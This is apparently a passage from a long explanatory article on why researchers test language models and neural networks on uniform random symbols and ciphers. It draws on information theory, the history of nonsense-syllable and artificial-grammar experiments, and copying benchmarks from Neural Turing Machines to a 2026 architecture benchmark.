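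OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it contains, which gives a second measure of difficulty besides accuracy. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely. Token counts can also differ when accuracy barely does. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% at forming them from second letters, but used far more tokens on the second-letter task, which is much rarer. A later model could therefore score perfectly on both likely and unlikely answers and still use more tokens on the unlikely ones.

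Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran nearly the same cipher test on slightly newer models. They compared 25 texts made of English words with 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts.

They attribute the gap to contamination, suggesting that GPT-4o had memorised how certain English words look in cipher. This is plausible for a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used and many tutorials copy. At that shift, GPT-4o was also much better at encoding English than nonsense (64% against 4%). Encoded text looks like gibberish in both cases, so a preference for likely output does not explain that difference well. Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for shifts of 6 and 9, which are rarer on the web but still had decoding gaps of 40 and 36 points.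 GPT-4o's encoding scores at those shifts were at or near zero for both kinds of text, so they do not help decide between the explanations.

In the same study, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B often kept rechecking its decoded nonsense because it was not English, and ran out of tokens before answering. Musawi and Lu tried DeepSeek-R1 on only one text. It decoded the text correctly but repeatedly wrote that the output "does not make sense in English". Similar rechecking might account for o1's extra tokens, although nobody outside OpenAI can read its reasoning to check.

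All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Apparently no one has published a rerun of the cipher tests on newer frontier models, so the current size of the effect is unmeasured. It could be much smaller, since newer models reason better and make fewer errors for the prior to influence. A rerun would have to stop the model from using code, because a few lines of Python can decode any shift cipher exactly, whether or not the answer is likely text.

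A more recent cipher experiment measured a different prior. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letter strings and asked which shift had produced them. They treated each model's preference for one shift over another as a sum:

observed log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence from the string + noise

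A random string hides no English message, so it gives no systematic evidence for any shift. Preferences that persist across many strings therefore come from the model's prior. Every model tested clearly favoured some shifts, and each had its own pattern. Random symbols can thus expose a prior as well as guard against one. However, this prior is over rules, so it does not measure how strongly the models prefer likely text as an answer.

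### Following rules with unfamiliar outputs

A model can still follow a rule when the right output looks nothing like its training text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) tested models on invented languages. "Stochastic parrot" is a common label for the view that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. The researchers described each language in words, without examples of correct output, and collected 50 responses per rule from each of GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 both with and without its reasoning mode. These were not the strongest models of 2026.

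In one test, every prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts asked for an ordinary English story, while others presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The rare pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57% in its typical new-language story, so listing the pairs in the prompt was not enough to make the model use them heavily. Of the models tested, only Llama-3 showed no reliable difference between the two instructions.

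Another test asked models to add an irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. When the instructions also said that this verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs of verbs. This goes against ordinary English, where neighbouring verbs usually have related meanings.

In the hardest tests, models translated into languages with about 15 or more interacting requirements, including new word orders and tense endings. In the first language, which used the ordinary alphabet, all the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. The second used mainly numbers and punctuation, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 in this language, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 had 0. Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally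 matched the answer key exactly.

The models are unlikely to have succeeded through direct recall. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that surface statistics alone cannot explain the models' behaviour. They add that familiar forms still constrain what the models write, and consider this consistent with the earlier cipher results.

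The second translation language had more requirements and gave familiar punctuation new uses, so the rule became harder as the output became less likely. The drop between the two languages therefore does not measure the language prior in the way the ciphers do. The study gives evidence that some models can follow an unfamiliar rule to an unlikely answer, whereas the cipher tests estimate how much accuracy falls when the answer becomes less likely but the rule stays the same. A model can follow such a rule and still be less accurate when the answer is unlikely. Even in 2023, GPT-4 decoded 13% of the shuffled sentences correctly, and a preference for likely English alone could not have produced those answers.

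## What does drawing symbols uniformly at random rule out?

In the cipher experiments, nobody could say in advance how much help a model would get from a likely answer. With uniform random symbols from a vocabulary of *V*, a simple calculation gives the most that guessing can contribute. For every position *i* in a string *x* and every symbol *a*,

P(*x*ᵢ = *a* given all the other symbols) = P(*x*ᵢ = *a*) = 1/*V*

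The first step follows from independence, because the other symbols carry no information about *x*ᵢ. The second holds because every symbol is equally likely. A guesser that has not read *x*ᵢ is therefore right with probability 1/*V*, however it chooses its guess, even if it knows English perfectly.

Each symbol in a copied or reversed string comes from exactly one symbol of the input, so the same limit applies to the output. If a model reads a fraction *r* of the input symbols, reproduces those correctly and guesses the rest, its expected token accuracy is

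*r* + (1 − *r*)/*V*

| Share of the input read | *V* = 2 | *V* = 26 | *V* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 75% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Nine tenths | 95% | 90.4% | 90.1% |

If a model ignores half of the input, guessing adds 25 points to its token accuracy when there are only two symbols, for a score of 75%. With 26 letters, guessing adds about two points, so a larger vocabulary can reduce the gain from guessing only slightly further.

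A model that has not read *k* of the symbols gets an exact match with probability 1/*V*ᵏ, where *V* is the number of possible symbols. If it has read none of a string of ten random letters, its chance is 1/26¹⁰, or about 7 in 10¹⁵. For ten binary symbols the chance is 1 in 1,024, so a large test could easily include a few lucky matches. A model that reads nine letters out of ten gets the whole string right only 3.8% of the time, although its token accuracy is above 90%.

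The formula assumes that a model either reads a symbol fully or gets no information about it. A model might instead retain partial information. For example, if it retains only that a letter is in the first half of the alphabet, it can guess the letter correctly one time in 13. That information must still come from the input, so any expected accuracy above 1/*V* shows that the model used the string.

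### What a guesser gains from English

A person can guess most of the letters in an English passage they haven't read. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) asked a subject to guess a passage one character at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter, and gave the correct character after each mistake. The subject guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%. If each character had been drawn uniformly at random from the 27, the expected number of correct guesses would have been about five.

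Shannon, who had founded information theory three years earlier, measured this predictability with entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol:

*H* = − Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

The sum runs over all the symbols, and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For *V* equally likely symbols, the entropy is log₂ *V*, the maximum for any distribution over those symbols. This gives 1 bit for binary symbols, 4.70 bits for 26 letters and 7 bits for 128 symbols. If the guesser knows some of the preceding letters, the formula uses the probabilities given those letters. These probabilities never change for random symbols, but for English they become more uneven as the guesser learns more letters, and the entropy falls.

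The table shows Shannon's estimates. The third column gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy (2 to the power *H*), and the last column gives the chance that the best first guess is right when the space counts as a letter.

| Preceding letters known | Bits per letter | Equivalent number of options | First guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters, any number known | 4.70 | 26 | 3.7% |
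| English, none | 4.14 | 18 | 18% |
| English, one | 3.56 | 12 | 29% |
| English, two | 3.3 | 10 | 36% |
| English, seven | about 2.3 | 5 | 66% |
| English, 100 | about 1 | 2 | 80% |

Knowing only the letter frequencies removes about half a bit of uncertainty and raises the success rate from 3.7% to 18%, mostly because the space character is so common. Knowing one letter removes another 0.6 bits and adds 11 percentage points. The first two English success rates come from frequency tables. The others come from a person making 100 guesses at each length, so they can vary by several points by chance.

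With 100 letters known, the entropy is about that of a choice between two equally likely options, which would give a success rate of 50%. The subject did much better because the uncertainty in English is unevenly spread. Most letters are nearly certain, while a few, especially at the beginnings of words, are hard to predict. Many letters in a copying test on English can therefore be guessed with almost no copying, and guesses succeed more often than the average number of bits would suggest.

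English is almost as predictable backwards as forwards. When Shannon's subject guessed each letter from the ones after it, 66 of 101 first guesses were right, compared with 70 when guessing forwards. The *n*-gram entropy of a text is exactly the same in both directions, so reversing English does not remove the confound.

Later measurements suggest that Shannon's short-range figures understated how much the preceding characters help predict the next one. Schürmann and Grassberger, in *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, counted letter sequences in about 70 million characters of English, including the Bible and Shakespeare. Counting the space as a character, they found an entropy of 3.32 bits for the next character when the previous one was known, the same as Shannon, but 2.73 bits when the previous two were known, compared with Shannon's 3.1. Shannon had warned that his 3.1 figure was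 less reliable because the available tables left out three-letter sequences that ran from one word into the next.

A recent estimate is fairly close to the long-range figure of about one bit. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict 925 stories from Reddit. The model's average loss was equivalent to 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Schürmann and Grassberger's own extrapolation was higher, at about 1.5 bits. There may be no single final value, since *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that predictions of web text were still improving after about 10,000 characters of context. The letters in a longer English test can therefore be easier to guess on average, while random letters carry 4.70 bits each at any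 length.

### How much a model must remember

Predictable text also takes less memory to copy. An LSTM or a state space model has to hold the whole string in its fixed-size memory before it starts writing. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) use this to prove a limit on what such models can copy.

Suppose the memory holds *b* bits, so that it has at most 2ᵇ possible states. Each state leads to one output, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs and can copy at most that many strings correctly. There are *V*ᴸ equally likely strings of length *L*. Therefore

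exact-match accuracy ≤ 2ᵇ / *V*ᴸ

A model needs about 300 × 4.70 = 1,410 bits of memory to copy every string of 300 random letters. With 1,400 bits, it could copy fewer than one string in 1,000. More weights would not help, because they cannot store which string the model has just read.

A typical 300-letter passage of English contains about 300 bits of information at one bit per letter, and 450 at 1.5 bits. A network whose weights held an excellent model of English could in principle store a short code for the passage and rebuild the text from it, copying the passage perfectly with less than a third of the memory that random letters require. Uniform random strings rule this out, since no code can shorten them on average. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026), for example, the compression program gzip left uniform random bytes at about their original size.

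The counting argument gives the minimum memory a model needs, but it does not show that a model with enough memory will succeed. Forty-five 32-bit numbers can store 1,410 bits, and modern state space models have far more than that. Jelassi and colleagues tested whether compression matters in practice by giving pretrained models passages of web text to copy, both in the original order and with the words shuffled. Shuffling, which makes a passage harder to compress, lowered the scores of both the Mamba state space models and the Pythia transformers. Mamba's scores fell further, and even the largest Mamba model copied none of the shuffled strings of length 300.

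Mamba's accuracy fell more than Pythia's, as one would expect if a fixed-size memory benefits from compression. But Pythia's accuracy also fell, even though it is a transformer and its memory is not a fixed size. Shuffled text is both unfamiliar and hard to compress, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Why the strings must be fresh

Random symbols do not by themselves stop a model from memorising a test. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers on a fixed set of uniform random strings. One random string gives no information about another, so a model can predict a string better than chance only by storing information about that string. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

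A published test of 1,000 ten-letter strings contains about 47,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with some 13,000 parameters could memorise all of it. The network could then identify most of the strings from their first three letters and produce the rest from memory, without reading further. It would score far above the 1/*V* limit because the strings would no longer be unpredictable to it.

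Drawing new strings after training restores the guarantee. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ strings of ten letters, so if a model trained on a billion of them, a new string would have at most a 7 in a million chance of being one it had seen. Storage limits memorization even further. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 160 million parameters could hold about 12 million such strings, fewer than one in ten million of those possible.

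Short strings get much less protection. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, analyses text made of independently drawn letters and spaces and derives a critical word length. Below it, each possible word tends to occur many times, and above it, most words occur once or never. The same reasoning applies to a training set of *N* random strings of equal length. Each possible string of length *k* occurs *N*/*V*ᵏ times on average, and this falls below one when

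*k* > log *N* / log *V*

For a billion strings, the critical length is between six and seven symbols with an alphabet of 26, and about 30 with an alphabet of two. Repeats become rare only when the strings are a few symbols longer than this.

Jelassi and colleagues generated new examples throughout training and drew 1,280 more for each test. At a length of 300 letters, it is practically impossible for a test string to repeat one from training. But training also included very short strings, and there are only 676 strings of two letters, so good performance at that length could come from memorization alone. Checking accuracy separately at each length avoids this problem.

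### When the guarantee holds

The symbols have to be independent as well as equally likely. Suppose an experimenter draws ten letters without repeating any. Each letter is still equally likely at each position, but a guesser who knows the first nine has only 17 options for the tenth. In a shuffled alphabet, the first 25 letters determine the last one.

Stronger dependence between symbols can leave a long string with very little information. One of the copying tests in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single random binary symbol, then repeatedly joins two copies of the string so far with a new random symbol between them. After nine rounds the string has 1,023 symbols but depends on only ten random choices, so its entropy is 10 bits, compared with 1,023 bits for the same number of independent, uniform binary symbols.

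Computers usually produce "random" symbols with a deterministic program, so the symbols are only approximately independent. This is unlikely to matter unless a model can discover the program's rule. The digits of π also follow a fixed rule, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave their network a million binary symbols derived from them. The network still needed 1.00 bit for each new symbol, the same as for a fair coin toss. On a deterministic sequence with a simpler rule, it needed only 0.04 bits per symbol.

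Equal frequencies matter just as much, because without them a model can beat chance by always writing the more common symbol. In another test used by Wen and colleagues, each binary string has its own probability for the first of the two symbols, chosen from seven values between 5% and 95%. At 95%, this strategy gets 95% of the tokens right, and each token carries only 0.29 bits of information. Averaged over the seven values, the strategy scores about 79%, compared with 50% on uniform binary strings.

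The rule must also produce outputs that are as random as its inputs. Copying, reversing and shifting letters along the alphabet all do this, because each turns different inputs into different outputs and can produce every possible string. Sorting does not, because a sorted string tends to begin with letters from early in the alphabet.

When all these conditions hold, a high score shows that the model read the symbols, but not how it found the right one to write next. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy uniform binary strings of up to 100 symbols. The models copied new uniform strings perfectly but did poorly on unbalanced strings. Guessing cannot explain the perfect scores. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models kept their place by matching neighbouring symbols, which works badly when the same runs recur often.

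### Training on random symbols and testing on them

A researcher can train a network from scratch on random symbols, or test an existing language model on them. The 1/*V* limit applies in both cases because it depends only on the strings and on the model not having seen them. But a low score is easier to interpret when the network was trained from scratch.

During training on random symbols, a network raises its average prediction error if it favours some symbols over others when predicting one it has not read. It should therefore end up with no language prior to help or mislead it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, provide a check on this. They further trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so that each sequence contained exactly 704 bits. The models memorised many of the training sequences.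 On 1,024 unseen sequences, their predictions never saved more than a quarter of a bit per sequence relative to the full 704, even after 256,000 training steps.

Training on artificial data does not remove the confound if the test still uses ordinary text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained their network only on sequences from randomly generated programs, so it had never seen a human language. They then tested it on Wikipedia articles in six languages, without changing its weights. Its loss began at about 8 bits per byte, the value for uniform guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. The network had learned the regularities from the text it was reading. Most copying tests are much shorter, but the result shows that a network can form expectations about text during a test as well as before it.

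A pretrained language model favors some tokens over others, even when the tokens are drawn uniformly at random. Tan and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text. Before any training on random sequences, its total loss on one such sequence was 1,165 bits, compared with 704 for an unbiased model. The excess is 7.2 bits per token, which means that the model gave the actual next token about 1/150 of the probability an unbiased model would have given it, taken as a geometric mean. The model's vocabulary consisted of exactly the 2,048 tokens used in the sequences, so the excess comes from how it distributed probability among those tokens.

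Tan and colleagues also report 1,068 bits for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,958 for Pythia-70M, two publicly available models. These figures are harder to interpret as a measure of a language prior. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and a model that assigned them all equal probability would need about 1,100 bits. Most of Qwen's excess could therefore come from assigning probability to tokens outside the 2,048 that the experimenters used. Pythia has a smaller vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so assigning them all equal probability would take only about 1,000 bits. Pythia needed almost twice that, which shows that its predictions were badly wrong for random tokens.

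These figures are for predicting a sequence without an earlier copy of it. In a copying test, the model also has the input, so the prior matters mainly where the model's reading of it is uncertain, as it was for GPT-4 in the cipher tests. A pretrained model could therefore have a working copying procedure and still score worse on random letters than a network with the same procedure and no knowledge of English.

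A pretrained model's score can also change because the tokenizer splits random strings into smaller tokens. When Larni and colleagues had models count the letters in English words without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Longer words usually need more tokens, so length probably explains part of that fall. The models did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but those random strings were probably shorter. If a pretrained model scores 80% on English and 70% on random letters, the ten-point difference combines the loss of help from English statistics, any harm from its English prior, and the effects of different tokens.

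## Where did the practice come from, and what did early experiments show?

Psychologists replaced text with meaningless material long before anyone trained a neural network. Hermann Ebbinghaus wanted to count how many readings it takes to learn something by heart, and he ran the experiments on himself. Poems and prose were poor material because a striking line or an association could make one passage easier to learn than another. In *Memory* (1885), he describes building about 2,300 syllables instead, each with a vowel sound between two consonants. He drew them at random to form lists.

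This was close to a uniform random draw, but the draws were not quite independent because Ebbinghaus set each syllable aside after using it until he had gone through the whole pool. He drew the 12th and last syllable of the first list from 2,289 syllables instead of 2,300, a difference that would hardly help a guesser. He also tried lists of numbers but gave them up because they had too few basic elements.

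For comparison, Ebbinghaus learned stanzas of Byron's *Don Juan* in English. He needed about eight readings before he could recite a stanza, which has about 80 syllables. A list of 12 nonsense syllables took him about 17 readings, and a list of 36 took 55. Extrapolating from his lists, he estimated that 80 to 90 nonsense syllables would take 70 to 80 readings, roughly ten times as many as the verse. That estimate goes far beyond his longest list, and he read the poem at a freer pace. He credited the advantage to meaning, rhythm, rhyme and a common language together, so familiar letter and word patterns account for an unknown part of it.

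Ebbinghaus also warned that his syllables were less uniform than they looked. Some lists were much harder to learn than others, and difficulty varied about as much as it did among passages of Byron. He suspected that his mother tongue made certain combinations of letters easier for him. Drawing syllables at random removed the regularities of language from the lists, but his learning could still be influenced by the regularities he already knew. Similarly, a pretrained language model tested on random tokens still has the regularities it learned from text.

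### Familiar fragments in artificial grammars

Language statistics can also enter an experiment through the training material. In artificial grammar learning, which the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in 1967, people study letter strings that follow hidden rules. The rules form a diagram of states joined by arrows, and each arrow adds a letter. The experimenter then tells people that there were rules and asks which new strings obey them. People usually do better than chance but cannot describe the rules in much detail, and Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar unconsciously.

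A simpler explanation is that people could score above chance without knowing any rule, by choosing the strings that looked familiar. Strings that obey the rules tend to contain letter pairs and triples that were common in the study list, while strings that break them often contain pairs that never appeared there. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau challenged Reber's inference on such grounds in experiments published in 1990, and replied to critics of that work in *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*.

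To separate the two explanations, Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, measured how familiar each test string's fragments were. A string's chunk strength is the average number of times that its pairs and triples occurred in the study list:

chunk strength = (1/*m*) × Σ count(*c*ⱼ in the study list)

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₘ are the pairs and triples in the string. For example, XXVXJ contains the pairs XX, XV, VX and XJ and the triples XXV, XVX and VXJ, so *m* is 7. This is an n-gram statistic whose counts come from the study list instead of from English.

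Uniform random strings have no grammar to learn, so Knowlton and Squire instead balanced the fragments across the answers. Half of their 32 test strings obeyed the rules, and the average chunk strength was nearly the same for these (7.2) as for the others (7.0). Each half contained eight strings with high chunk strength and eight with low. Before the test, 18 healthy adults and 11 patients with amnesia studied 23 strings twice. The table gives the percentage of test strings that they accepted as following the rules.

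| Test strings | Healthy adults | Patients with amnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the rules, high chunk strength | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| Obey the rules, low chunk strength | 62.5 | 63.7 |
| Break the rules, high chunk strength | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Break the rules, low chunk strength | 28.1 | 30.7 |

Familiar fragments nearly doubled the rate at which healthy adults accepted strings that broke the rules, but made almost no difference for strings that obeyed them. An ordinary test would mostly compare the top row with the bottom one, a gap of 36.5 points for healthy adults. Obeying the rules made a difference of only 9.7 points when chunk strength was high but 34.4 points when it was low, so no single share of the 36.5 points can be attributed to knowledge of the rules.

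Balancing one statistic can leave others unbalanced. Knowlton and Squire note that their measure ignores runs longer than three letters, which people might have remembered. In a further experiment, they therefore changed the letters between study and test so that no fragment could look familiar. Healthy adults still classified 56% to 61% of the strings correctly, depending on the grammar, compared with 60% to 66% when the letters stayed the same and 50% expected by chance.

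The researchers concluded that people learn something abstract as well as specific fragments. They suggested that the abstract part may be a pattern of repetition, such as a rule that one doubled letter cannot follow another. Such a pattern would be more abstract than a list of letter pairs but much less than the full grammar. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reexamined experiments with changed letters and argued that the small effects typical of this research are hard to interpret.

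Researchers still debate what people learn, and they still use this control. *Procedural or declarative deficit in adults with developmental dyslexia?*, a recent study of the same kind, includes 20 new grammatical strings made of common letter pairs and 20 made of rare ones. Researchers can now also use the measure in tests of neural networks. *SYMSeqBench* (Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates rule-based sequences for these tests and for experiments on people, and calculates their chunk strength.

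### Copying random vectors

Neural network researchers adopted meaningless symbols mainly to test memory. The Neural Turing Machine is a network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) trained it to copy sequences of random binary vectors. Each vector had eight bits, giving 256 possible vectors, and each training sequence contained 1 to 20 vectors. The network received no input while it wrote the copy, so it could not use the correct earlier vectors to help produce the later ones.

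An ordinary LSTM learned the task more slowly than the Neural Turing Machine but eventually copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly. Its copies deteriorated quickly beyond that length, while the Neural Turing Machine made very few mistakes at 50 vectors. In an example with 120 vectors, the Neural Turing Machine wrote one vector twice, and this single error pushed every later vector one place back.

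Graves and colleagues also looked at how the network used its memory. It wrote each vector to the next location, went back to the start, and read the same locations in order. This pattern is more direct evidence of a copying procedure than the score alone.

Another of their tasks instead tested how well a network learns local statistics. For each sequence, they drew a new random table that gave the probability of the next bit after every possible run of five bits, and the network had to work out these probabilities as it read. Here the Neural Turing Machine was only slightly better than the LSTM. A test of n-gram prediction would therefore have shown little of the difference between the two networks that appeared in the copying task.

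### Sequences of 128 meaningless symbols

A year later, in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015) combined uniform random symbols with a systematic test on longer sequences. They were interested in tasks such as translation, which turn one sequence into another. They drew each symbol independently from 128 equally likely ones and chose training lengths uniformly between 8 and 64. There are close to 10¹³⁵ possible training sequences, so there was practically no chance that one would repeat during training. They tested the models on 1,000 new sequences at the training lengths and another 1,000 with between 65 and 128 symbols.

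The models had to copy each string, reverse it, or swap the symbols within each neighbouring pair, so that *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄ became *a*₂*a*₁*a*₄*a*₃. The researchers compared LSTMs of one to eight layers with smaller LSTMs that had an extra memory of unlimited size. This memory took one of three forms:

- A stack returns the most recent item first, which suits reversal.
- A queue returns the oldest item first, which suits copying.
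- A deque, or double-ended queue, allows both.

An ordinary stack either stores an item or does not, and gradient-based training cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice in small steps. Grefenstette and colleagues therefore gave every stored item a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose the network stores *a* with strength 0.8 and then *b* with strength 0.5. Reading takes a total strength of 1 from the top down, so it returns a mix of *b* and *a*, each weighted by 0.5. Removing a strength of 0.7 deletes all of *b* and leaves *a* with 0.6. If the network learns to use only strengths close to 0 and 1, the memory behaves like an ordinary stack.

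The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent, first at the training lengths and then on the longer strings. The last two tasks use sentences from small artificial grammars.

| Task | Best plain LSTM | With stack | With queue | With deque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 98 → 1 | 89 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Reversal | 95 → 4 | 100 → 100 | 44 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| Swapping pairs | 54 → 2 | 44 → 0 | 55 → 55 | 55 → 53 |
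| Moving the verb | 98 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Adding gender to articles | 98 → 99 | 93 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The symbols in the copying task were random, so a model that had not read a symbol could guess it only one time in 128. The LSTM's 98% at the training lengths must therefore have come from reading and storing the string. But at those lengths the LSTM was only two points behind the model with a queue, and a clear difference between them appeared only on strings longer than 64 symbols.

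On longer strings, the LSTM correctly copied an average of roughly 48 symbols, or half the string, before making a mistake. Its memory was large enough in principle. A string of 128 symbols contains 896 bits, and the four-layer LSTM that did best on copying carried more than a thousand numbers from one step to the next. The LSTM had apparently learned a way of storing strings that worked only up to about the lengths it was trained on.

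The perfect scores also depended heavily on the design of the memories. A model with a queue can copy any string by adding each symbol as it arrives and then removing them one at a time, so it has little to learn. When the memory did not suit the task, as with a queue on reversal, accuracy on the longer strings was zero. Even with a suitable memory, learning in early trials varied greatly with the network's random starting weights, because a network that began by removing each item straight after storing it got little signal that keeping the item would help. The researchers fixed this by starting every network with a slight bias against removal.

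### Why swapping pairs stopped near 55%

No model got beyond 55% exact match on swapping neighbours, though the task seems easier than reversing a whole string. Grefenstette and colleagues also recorded how much of each output was correct before the first error. The model with a queue averaged 98% on this measure for the longer strings, so its mistakes must have come very near the end.

The researchers found that the results were consistent with a failure on the last two symbols. They suggest that the models learned to swap pairs but also tried to swap the end-of-sequence marker about half the time. This would make about half of the outputs wrong, but only in their last few symbols. On a string of average length, that is about 3% of the output in half the cases, which matches the 98%. The plateau is therefore compatible with the models having almost learned the swapping procedure, although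 the researchers did not test their explanation directly.

### Equal frequencies with structure left in

The grammar tasks imitate two problems in translation. In one, the model moves verbs towards the end, as German does in some clauses. In the other, it replaces "the" and "a" with German articles that agree with the gender of the noun. Grefenstette and colleagues divided the vocabulary into classes, such as subjects, objects and verbs, and made every word within a class equally likely. This kept the tasks similar to the ones with random symbols, but the grammar still determined which class could come next.

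In the gender task, for example, only 25 nouns can follow "der", all masculine, so a guesser who knew the grammar would get the noun right one time in 25, compared with one in 128 for a random symbol. Articles are even easier to guess. Two of the six equally likely combinations of article and gender use "ein", so always guessing "ein" would be right a third of the time. Equal word frequencies don't remove these regularities, because the words are not independent.

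Plain LSTMs scored 98% or 99% on these tasks even when the sentences were longer than any in training. Grefenstette and colleagues attribute this to short local dependencies, which dominate the longer ones in these grammars. That can't be the whole explanation, because local context only narrows the next word down to a class, and a model that guessed among 25 or more equally likely words would almost never get a long sentence entirely right. The LSTMs must have carried the identity of most words over from the input. The grammar may have made the words easier to store or to keep in order, but the experiment does not show which. The contrast with copying is still informative, because the same type of network appeared able to handle longer sequences only when the material had structure.

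### The reviewers' objection

NIPS accepted *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* and published its reviews, in which all four referees asked for experiments on real data. One called the tasks toy problems. Another argued that real translation may not have the properties the artificial tests measure. If translation mostly involves short-range dependencies, a network that fails to copy 128 random symbols might still translate well.

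In their reply, Grefenstette and colleagues argued that some of their tasks were harder than natural language in one respect. Translation systems can rely partly on a language model of the target, which predicts each output word from the ones before it. They wrote that in tasks such as reversal and swapping pairs, such a model "cannot bear the brunt of the generative process", because the output has no local regularities. This is an early, explicit statement of the reason for using random symbols. The argument does not apply to their grammar tasks, and it leaves open the question of relevance. The researchers accepted that language tasks were the real test and said they planned to run them.

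One referee also wanted a comparison with attention, and the researchers replied that attention and their memories were complementary. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable external memory beats a plain LSTM at copying long random strings, but not that it beats attention, which transformers later depended on.

### Tests of new architectures in 2026

Researchers still use tasks of this kind to compare designs before paying for large training runs. *Learning to Transduce* (Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) described copying and reversal as "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks of one function at a time. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a benchmark released that November. The benchmark collects 16 tasks from earlier papers on new architectures, including reversal from the 2015 study, because researchers had been using different versions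 under different names. Reversal, for example, had also appeared as "reverse" and "palindrome".

They trained 24 architectures on each task, with roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters per model. Most fall into four groups. Transformers and their variants use attention. Diagonal linear networks, which include state space models such as Mamba, scale each number in a fixed-size memory separately at every step. Delta-rule networks also have a fixed-size memory, but they can replace the value stored under a particular key. LSTMs and the similar gated recurrent units (GRUs) update their memory with nonlinear functions.

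| Skill | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of pairs given in the input | 3 | Attention does best, with some delta-rule networks close behind |
| Copying | 3 | Transformers and several delta-rule networks beat state space models, LSTMs and GRUs |
| Memorising fixed pairs | 1 | Almost all do well |
| Counting and sorting by frequency | 2 | Hard for almost all |
| Stack operations | 2 | Most do well with one stack, but results vary with four |
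| Formal languages | 3 | Most succeed within the known limits of their design |
| Tracking a changing state | 2 | LSTMs and GRUs do clearly best, while attention and linear networks score near zero |

Nearly every design could store fixed key-value pairs in its weights, but the designs differed widely at recall, where a key's value changes between sequences and the network has to find it in the input. As the last row shows, the networks that copied best could not keep a running total modulo 10, so copying is not a reliable measure of general ability.

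*Tasklets* is a less demanding test of copying than the 2015 experiment in some ways. Its test strings have 128 symbols, the same as in training, so a model that copies only familiar lengths can score perfectly. The network also sees the correct earlier symbols while predicting each new one, so one mistake doesn't disrupt the rest of the copy. The paper gives the vocabulary size (292 tokens) but not the probability of each symbol in the copying tasks, and the accuracy expected from guessing depends on both.

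Zuhri and colleagues use a fixed set of 100,000 training examples per task, which a model can see up to 16 times. Even so, memorisation is unlikely to explain good copying. If the symbols are uniform, the source strings contain about 100 million bits, and a model of this size could store less than 1% of that at the 3.6 bits per parameter measured in other transformers. A more important qualification is that Zuhri and colleagues deliberately kept the models' memories smaller than the sequences, which puts designs with a fixed-size memory at a disadvantage against transformers.

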